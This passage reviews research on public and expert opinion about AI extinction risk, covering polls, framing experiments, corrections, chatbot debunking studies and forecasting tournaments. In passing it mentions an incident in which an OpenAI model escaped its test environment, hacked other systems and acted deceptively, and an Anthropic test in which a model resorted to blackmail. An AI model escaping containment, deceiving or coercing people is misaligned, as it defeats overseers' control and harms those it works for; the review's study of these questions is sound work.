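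Naming a cause did seem to raise concern. The second poll first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43 percent were concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66 percent were concerned, although anyone worried about that should also have been worried about the human race ending. A question about AI and extinction may therefore create some of the concern it measures, as a short message with the same frame would.

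Different wording produces much higher figures. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. People more readily agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac also conducted its poll after a series of warnings about AI agents acting against their makers' wishes, so concern may have been unusually high that month. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported another high figure the same month. None of these figures can be used to extend YouGov's series.

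YouGov found a lower figure when its question didn't single out AI. In March 2026, it asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. Some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Many people who worry about AI and human survival may be picturing human misuse of AI rather than a rebellious machine. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Most Americans also don't want to halt AI development. Thirty percent said US companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent said companies should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

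### A likely catastrophe that few voters prioritize

Most voters who expect AI to cause extinction don't treat it as a leading political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue.

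These figures imply that expecting extinction hardly affected voters' priorities. About 2 percent of voters (27 minus 25) both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two issues, which is about 7 percent of those who thought it likely. Another 4 percent ranked AI that high but didn't think extinction likely, which is about 5 percent of everyone who didn't think it likely (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, but the published numbers allow the first group's share to be at most about 11 percent.

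Voters may not have thought through what their answer implies, or they may believe that politicians can't do anything about it. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives. Jain compared it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If the comparison holds, an extinction warning could leave people with a belief that has little influence until an event makes it feel urgent. A poll that measures only concern would not distinguish such a belief from an active political demand.

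### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

The best-known version of the distraction argument appeared in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said supporters of the movement against AI catastrophe were obsessed with one kind of disaster to the exclusion of others.

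*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. One version assumes that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) increases hype about AI and investment in it, and that this hype draws attention away from present harms. Either assumption could be false. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it attracted money and also made people worry about how fast AI was developing. Greater investment could also lead journalists and regulators to look harder at present harms. According to the paper, however, technology executives could distract from those harms if they resist regulation while promoting self-regulation.

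*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether extinction warnings distract the public. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

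In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

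Participants then rated several kinds of harm. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as good evidence of an effect.

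| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
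| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm went up, though only one increase was clearly larger than chance would produce. If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harm, these ratings should have fallen. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing both extinction and immediate harm, perhaps because the headlines raised their opinion of AI's power in general.

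The one decline was in the second experiment, where people who read about extinction expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment found no decline, and its result is probably more reliable because it was larger and had people rate every statement about each kind of harm instead of one chosen at random. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a distracting effect limited to Britain could have appeared in the second but not the third.

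Participants also expected immediate harm much more than existential harm to begin with. In the third experiment, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm and more likely to do so, but rated the two about equally for impact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

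### What five headlines can't show

If each extinction story had a tiny distracting effect, it would not be detectable after people read five headlines once, but it might add up over years and hundreds of stories. Pretreatment could also have hidden an effect if earlier news stories had already distracted the control group as much as everyone else.

The experiments also allowed people to rate every danger highly. But money, newspaper space and lawmakers' time are limited, so one concern can take them away from another even if individuals worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this debate. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether they divert funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing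 AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

In the news, at least, extinction had not taken over, since Allaham and colleagues found nearly twice as many articles that reported discrimination.

YouGov's polls don't show a clear trade-off between concern about extinction and concern about other AI risks either. The share of American workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI was 35 percent in July 2023 and March 2024, 34 percent in August 2024 and 35 percent in June 2025, while concern about extinction fell and rose. When concern about extinction increased in the spring of 2025, so did concern about deepfakes and dependence on technology.

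The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, but extinction warnings probably did not cause the drop. It looks like displacement because concern about extinction was growing at the time. However, workers' fear for their own jobs did not fall, and Pew found that more Americans expected job losses nationally in 2026 than in 2024.

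### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 exposed people to the extinction frame much more than a few headlines would. The audience heard Nate Soares speak for about 13 minutes, listened to a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then asked questions. Of roughly 180 people, 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

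The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates how much people changed their estimates. Participants chose among ranges such as 40–60 percent, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so a few people moving to the next range can shift the median by 20 points. The average rose by only 6 points. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

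People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Pretreatment is a natural explanation, since people who had already heard the arguments had less to learn. But if earlier exposure had permanently raised their estimates of the risk, they should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and estimates before the event had no significant relationship with familiarity. The effect of earlier exposure may have faded, or newcomers may have come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only if they were already worried.

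The familiarity measure is also limited because participants rated their prior knowledge after the event. Someone who had just found the arguments surprising may have concluded that they had known little about them. The apparent decline among experts comes from two people.

The survey also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have felt pressure to report more concern, even though their answers were anonymous. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised the estimates both times.

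Despite those problems, the event hints at whether changed views last. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little. In the health care experiment by Druckman and colleagues, people who became surer of their opinions were better at resisting the other side. If that applies here, newcomers who left the event more worried and more certain might keep their new estimates longer than people who had only read a headline. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again to find out.

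### Messages designed to win support

Campaigners have run their own tests to find messages that persuade people to act or to support regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and fail to connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that took part, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group.

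This result is about motivation more than belief. The Argument's survey found that people can think extinction likely and still not make it a priority. The researchers propose campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for rules that would reduce AI's risks more broadly. If that works, concern about present harms could build support for preventing extreme ones, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

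Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a similar search for a message in favor of safety rules. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed regulations.

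In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account made future catastrophes seem plausible to people who had dismissed them.

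Science fiction came up again in the second round, when participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious notes that it may have prompted this by acknowledging in its script that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The references may have given participants a familiar way to understand the incident. They did not seem to make participants dismiss it, which is how Vicsek and Pinter feared people might respond to real warnings.

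This is some of the best available evidence that an event can convince people when an elite cue does not, but it is weak. Engagious gives no sample sizes, had no control group, and was looking for a message that worked. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Participants in the first round supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a more convincing extinction warning may add little to that support.

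A small pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had more striking results. After about three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But participants were judging how much their own views had changed, and they may have overstated the change to please the researcher.

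### How much of a warning might remain

No follow-up survey is reported for any of these tests, so it is unknown how much of an extinction warning's effect lasts. If the effect of the extinction headlines faded as much as the effect of AI conversations did in the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would shrink from 0.28 points on a five-point scale to about 0.04.

An effect that small would be very hard to detect. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment had about 750 people in each group. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, two groups of that size would need to differ by about 0.1 points for the difference to stand out from chance. Detecting a difference of 0.04 points would require nearly 5,000 people per group at the follow-up.

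## Do corrections and reassurance lower concern about AI?

Corrections usually change what people think is true, at least for a few days, but they change how people feel much less. Concern about AI is largely a feeling, and it often rests on forecasts, which nobody can correct the way they would correct a factual error.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Suppose someone says that a single chatbot question uses as much electricity as a household does in a day, that AI will end humanity by 2100, and that no company should be allowed to take that risk. The electricity claim is factual, and a measurement can show that it is false. The extinction claim is a forecast, so a critic can find mistakes in the reasoning or propose a different probability, but can't replace it with a known answer. The claim about companies is a value judgment, and people can hold it whatever the facts turn out to be.

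When concern falls after someone corrects a false fact, people are probably better informed. This is less clear when someone has told them that extinction is unlikely, because they may have been falsely reassured.

Even a purely factual correction may not reduce concern. *From Perception to Action* (2026) reports a survey of 77 people about the energy that chatbots use. About half called themselves well aware of it, but 88 percent misjudged it, some guessing too high and others too low. The paper puts a ChatGPT prompt at roughly 0.30 to 0.40 watt-hours and a Google search at about 0.04. The figure for a prompt sounds trivial if people are told that a ten-watt bulb uses 0.3 watt-hours in less than two minutes, but not if they are told that a prompt uses about eight to ten times as much energy as a search. The same correction could calm people who had guessed too high and alarm those who had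 guessed too low.

Forty-six percent of participants said energy figures would influence how they used AI, but only 30 percent supported energy-based limits on use. The 46 percent were predicting their own behavior, which people often do badly.

### What remains after a correction

*I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes and repeats the classic demonstration of the continued influence effect, a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. In the original experiment, American psychology students read messages about a warehouse fire. Some read that a closet had contained carelessly stored flammable materials, and later that it had been empty. The others read only that it had been empty. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but students who had seen the false report mentioned the flammable materials more often when they explained the fire.

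Laurent and colleagues ran a French version with 44 people. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to questions such as where the explosions had probably happened. As in the original study, those who had read the false report relied on it more than the control group did. The sample was small, but the original effect was so large that eight people per group should have been enough to detect it.

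One explanation is that the false claim and the correction compete in memory. A reminder can bring the claim to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort. Someone might accept that a frightening robot video was staged and still think of it when a pollster asks whether robots are dangerous.

A correction may even introduce the claim it denies. In later experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers, the control group never saw the false report, but read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had read the original report. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the correction had given them the idea. Laurent and colleagues object that people may have thought of it on their own, and that the equal results could also mean the correction worked. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, a company that promises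 its AI will not turn on humanity could worry people who had never considered the possibility.

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people who had been told about the continued influence effect in advance relied less on retracted information, but did not stop relying on it. A vaguer warning that journalists don't always check their facts helped even less.

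Feelings can outlast a correction too. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) found in three experiments that negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. *Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) notes that this can happen after a successful correction, when people no longer believe the claim. If a newspaper reported that a chatbot leaked patients' records and then retracted the story, readers might accept the retraction but keep their initial distrust, or they might reason that a company accused of one leak has probably had others.

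Eight experiments during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants, measured how much fact-checks changed beliefs and feelings. The original article on these experiments overstated how long the effects lasted, and *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* gives new figures.

| Fact-check result | Original article | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on beliefs remaining after one week | 66% | 48.9% |
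| Effect on beliefs remaining after more than two weeks | 50% | 34.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Effect on feelings toward the people and institutions involved | Under one-quarter of a point | 0.80 points |

The one-week figure is close to what other short messages retain. The later figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from below zero to 76 percent. It is also an average of very different results. Of the six corrections the researchers followed that long, only one still had a clear effect, and that effect had barely faded.

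Fact-checks changed beliefs about 13 times as much as they changed feelings. If the same ratio held for AI, a correction that reduced belief in a false claim by 13 points would reduce concern by only about one point, and that reduction would perhaps shrink to half a point after a week. Few polls could detect a change that small. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured warmth toward politicians and institutions, not worry about a technology.

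Studies have rarely found that correcting a false claim makes people believe it more strongly, as some researchers once feared. In the experiments on AI and jobs, pessimists became less pessimistic after reading reassuring evidence. If a false claim about AI survives correction, the more likely reason is that the correction's effect fades while politicians and the media keep repeating the claim.

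### Conversations that changed firm beliefs

Longer and more personal corrections can last much better. The best-known evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought people believed these theories because of needs such as security or uniqueness, and would therefore defend them against any evidence.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory and gave it each person's evidence so it could answer that evidence directly. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

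Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant fading in the effect. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, three-quarters of its original size.

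That is far more than in the studies of political persuasion by chatbots, where about 40 percent of the effect remained after one month. The subject may explain the difference. Evidence can help answer whether a secret plot exists, and someone who has stopped believing in one may rarely hear the claim again, whereas a person persuaded to support a policy keeps hearing arguments against it. Concern about extinction seems closer to the policy case, because it depends on a forecast and the arguments on both sides are still in the news.

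The content of the conversations seems to matter more than how people hold them. *Just the facts* tested eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect remained after most of the changes. Correcting one theory also reduced belief in 15 others by about 3 points on average, although the conversations had not covered them.

Belief fell less among people who considered their theory more important, and by only 5.8 points among those who gave it the highest importance rating. It also fell less among people with less trust in generative AI, which would make it harder for a chatbot to reassure people about chatbots. Even so, the researchers estimated that belief fell by about 10 points among those with minimal trust.

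In 2026 *Science*, which published the study, formally warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had applied their exclusion rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. In files posted that September, Costello and colleagues included 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still reported a drop in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The immediate effect therefore looks solid, but the evidence that it lasts comes only from the first experiment, which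 had 748 participants after the correction.

Chatbots can also persuade people of things that are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for the theory in some conversations and against it in others, and it changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative. Later corrections reversed the effect, so evidence can sometimes undo a first message, though these beliefs were new rather than long-held.

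When a chatbot lowers someone's fear of AI, that doesn't show the fear was mistaken, because the chatbot might have raised it just as well with different instructions. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but that safeguard is harder to apply to forecasts because honest experts disagree widely about them.

### Would more neutral language help?

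Some critics think the public misunderstands AI partly because people describe it as if it were human. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the program has experiences. If such language causes exaggerated fears, more neutral wording should reduce them.

Betty Li Hou and three colleagues tested this idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave US adults with no background in computer science seven or eight pages of articles to read. Some people read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each set came in two versions, one that described the systems in humanlike terms and one that used neutral language. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the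 models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral one said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three real publications: a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic about a model that resorted to blackmail during a test. Hou and colleagues added this group to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. After they excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

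The table shows how average answers changed on three five-point scales. Positive numbers mean a more favorable view of AI's effect on society, more confidence in safety testing, or more fear of losing control.

| Packet | Effect on society | Safety testing | Losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
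| Recommendation systems, humanlike | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The choice of language made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. They judged each with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results would be if language had an effect than if it had none. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

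The Doomsday packet clearly changed two of the 13 outcomes, those on AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and safety testing (37). A Bayes factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. There was moderate evidence of no change in three outcomes, including the combined measure of whether AI would replace people's work, and the results for the other eight were inconclusive.

These tests compared people's answers before and after reading, which may have hidden an effect on fear of losing control. The questions about that fear changed between the two rounds. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged alarming ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people would agree with the alarming statements whatever they had read, so the fear appears to fall in every group. It is fairer to compare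 the groups with each other. The Doomsday readers' score fell by about 0.2 points less than that of people who read about language models, and about 0.6 points less than that of people who read about recommendation systems. The Doomsday packet may therefore have made people more afraid of losing control, but the researchers did not test this comparison.

The same calculation makes the two clear effects look larger. The other four groups became more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.10 points on average, so the Doomsday readers ended up half a point lower relative to them. The gap for safety testing is also half a point.

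The other four packets resemble a short lesson in how AI works, so the small improvements are weak evidence that such lessons might reassure people. The question about society was worded the same before and after, so a change in wording can't explain the improvement there. But none of the improvements was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. There was also no group that read nothing, so people may just answer a little more favorably the second time.

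The results give little support to the idea that neutral wording would reduce public concern. They fit Carpenter's finding that the name "killer robots" barely affected opposition to autonomous weapons. Coppock's distinction between emphasis and new information may explain why, since changing "thinks" to "processes" gives readers no new information, while a report of blackmail does. Neutral language may still be preferable for other reasons, such as accuracy.

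The experiment does not rule out a slower effect. People have read and heard humanlike descriptions of AI for years, and half an hour with a neutral text may not undo their influence. Many also use chatbots that call themselves "I", which could influence them more than anything a journalist writes. Hou and colleagues measured opinions only once after the reading, so the Doomsday packet's effect may have faded within weeks.

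In a separate task, people described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. Those who read doomsday articles described the chatbot in more humanlike terms after reading than before, so frightening articles may spread such language, rather than the language causing fear. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, below the paper's own threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

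### Reassurance from companies and the president

Outside the laboratory, companies and politicians have tried to reassure the whole country. OpenAI, for example, ran its first Super Bowl commercial in February 2025. Pew's measure of concern stayed almost level from August 2024 to June 2026, but the polls can't show whether AI advertising had no effect or offset a rise in concern.

President Trump's remarks in the fall of 2026 look like a better test, because they were sudden and came from someone whom many Republicans trust. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Journalists disagreed about what he was dismissing. Mwanza (2026), in *President Trump Declares AI Concerns a 'Hoax'*, thought he meant warnings of an existential threat, while Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax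 claim that fails*, thought he meant the backlash against AI, which he blamed on Democrats. Stan noted that 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in a poll that same week. This is evidence that the backlash was not purely Democratic, though people can oppose data centers without fearing that AI will destroy humanity.

Trump's tone then softened. *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that he abruptly ended a session with reporters in late September when a journalist began to challenge the "hoax" remark. On October 4 he announced a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026,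 *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

None of this was strictly a correction. Calling a warning a hoax questions the honesty of the people who give it but offers no fact that contradicts the warning. It is closer to an elite cue, and a single cue loses about half its effect within days.

Americans as a whole were not reassured. Most still said AI was developing too fast in the AP-NORC poll that Scripps News reported on October 8. KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), published on October 21, reported that 57 percent viewed AI negatively, citing risks such as hacking and job loss. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and in September, the month of the "hoax" remark, and found almost no change in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good.

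KTRH's figure can't show a change from earlier polls because those polls asked different questions, and KTRH's summary doesn't name the pollster. Quinnipiac's two polls used the same wording, but they were six months apart, and people heard a series of warnings about AI agents in between. The remark also came during a campaign for Congress, when other politicians were talking about AI.

National polls could easily miss a real effect. Suppose Republicans make up 45 percent of adults, and the remark lowered concern by 5 points, but only among them. The national figure would fall by about 2 points (0.45 × 5), while two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about 4 points by chance. If Democrats reacted against Trump and became more concerned, the national figure might not change at all.

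Comparing the parties would help, because news that affected everyone equally would cancel out:

effect on the party gap = change among Republicans − change among Democrats

But Pew's polls show that the parties were already moving apart, so the gap might have widened that fall even if Trump had said nothing. His later change of tone could help distinguish his influence from that trend. If Republicans were following Trump, their concern should have fallen after September 14 and risen at least partway back after the remark about guardrails. A long-term trend would have continued in one direction. A pollster that had questioned the same people in August, October and late November could look for that pattern.

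## Do experts and policymakers revise their first views of AI risk?

If later information changes early views of AI, the change should be easiest to find among experts and policymakers. Experts hear more of the arguments about AI's dangers than most voters do, and policymakers have advisers to explain those arguments. Neri and Cozman, cited by Brauner and colleagues, argue that experts' public statements can also make other people more aware of particular AI risks, such as extinction.

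Experts have shifted by years or even decades their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but their estimates of the danger have changed much less. Governments have changed the words they use for AI risk, which is weak evidence of what officials believe.

### How wording changes experts' answers

It is easier to tell whether experts have changed their minds if we know how firm their answers were. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They randomly assigned different versions of several questions to measure the effect of wording.

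In one set of questions, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table shows the answers from the 2023 survey and from a smaller one in 2022.

| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Average, 2022 | Average, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
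| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% | Not asked | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. Yet the median for the second was twice the median for the first in both years. The 2023 averages differ by 3.2 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.3. Describing a specific route to extinction probably made it easier to imagine, much as naming nuclear weapons raised concern in YouGov's poll. But the medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10.

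Answers about timing are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers were given a set of years and asked how likely this was by each one, and they put the even-odds date 34 years away. The other half were given a set of probabilities and asked for the years, and they put it 17 years away.

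A third version asked about occupations instead of tasks. Combining both formats, the surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are so far apart, but note that people in the occupations group had first considered specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have made full automation seem harder.

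A researcher who said 17 years in one survey and 34 in the next might therefore have changed only the format of the answer. Only surveys that used the same wording can be safely compared, and those do show a real shift. The forecast date for all tasks moved just one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Each survey questioned different people. The 2023 edition also covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

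### A tournament that changed few minds

Unlike the 2023 survey, which only recorded opinions, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to change them. It brought together 169 people from June through October 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away.

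Participants forecast threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would forecast. Even so, few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. A bad forecast about next year may soon embarrass the person who made it, but nobody will check a forecast about 2100 for decades. To support this explanation, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk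 made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried other participants were.

Some participants gave a simpler explanation, that the format was exhausting. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details. Teammates were mostly anonymous. Another reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

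### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its next project, an adversarial collaboration, to answer these objections. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, often with a neutral moderator. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it.

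The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. They argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, usually with a moderator.

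The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
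| Average estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

One more skeptic gave a higher figure at the end, but only to correct a typing error.

Half of the 22 participants finished at least slightly closer to the other side, and the gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth. But the discussions probably explain only part of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers or the public were taking the risk more seriously. One went from 60 to 30 percent partly for this reason. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part, so it can't show how much the arguments added.

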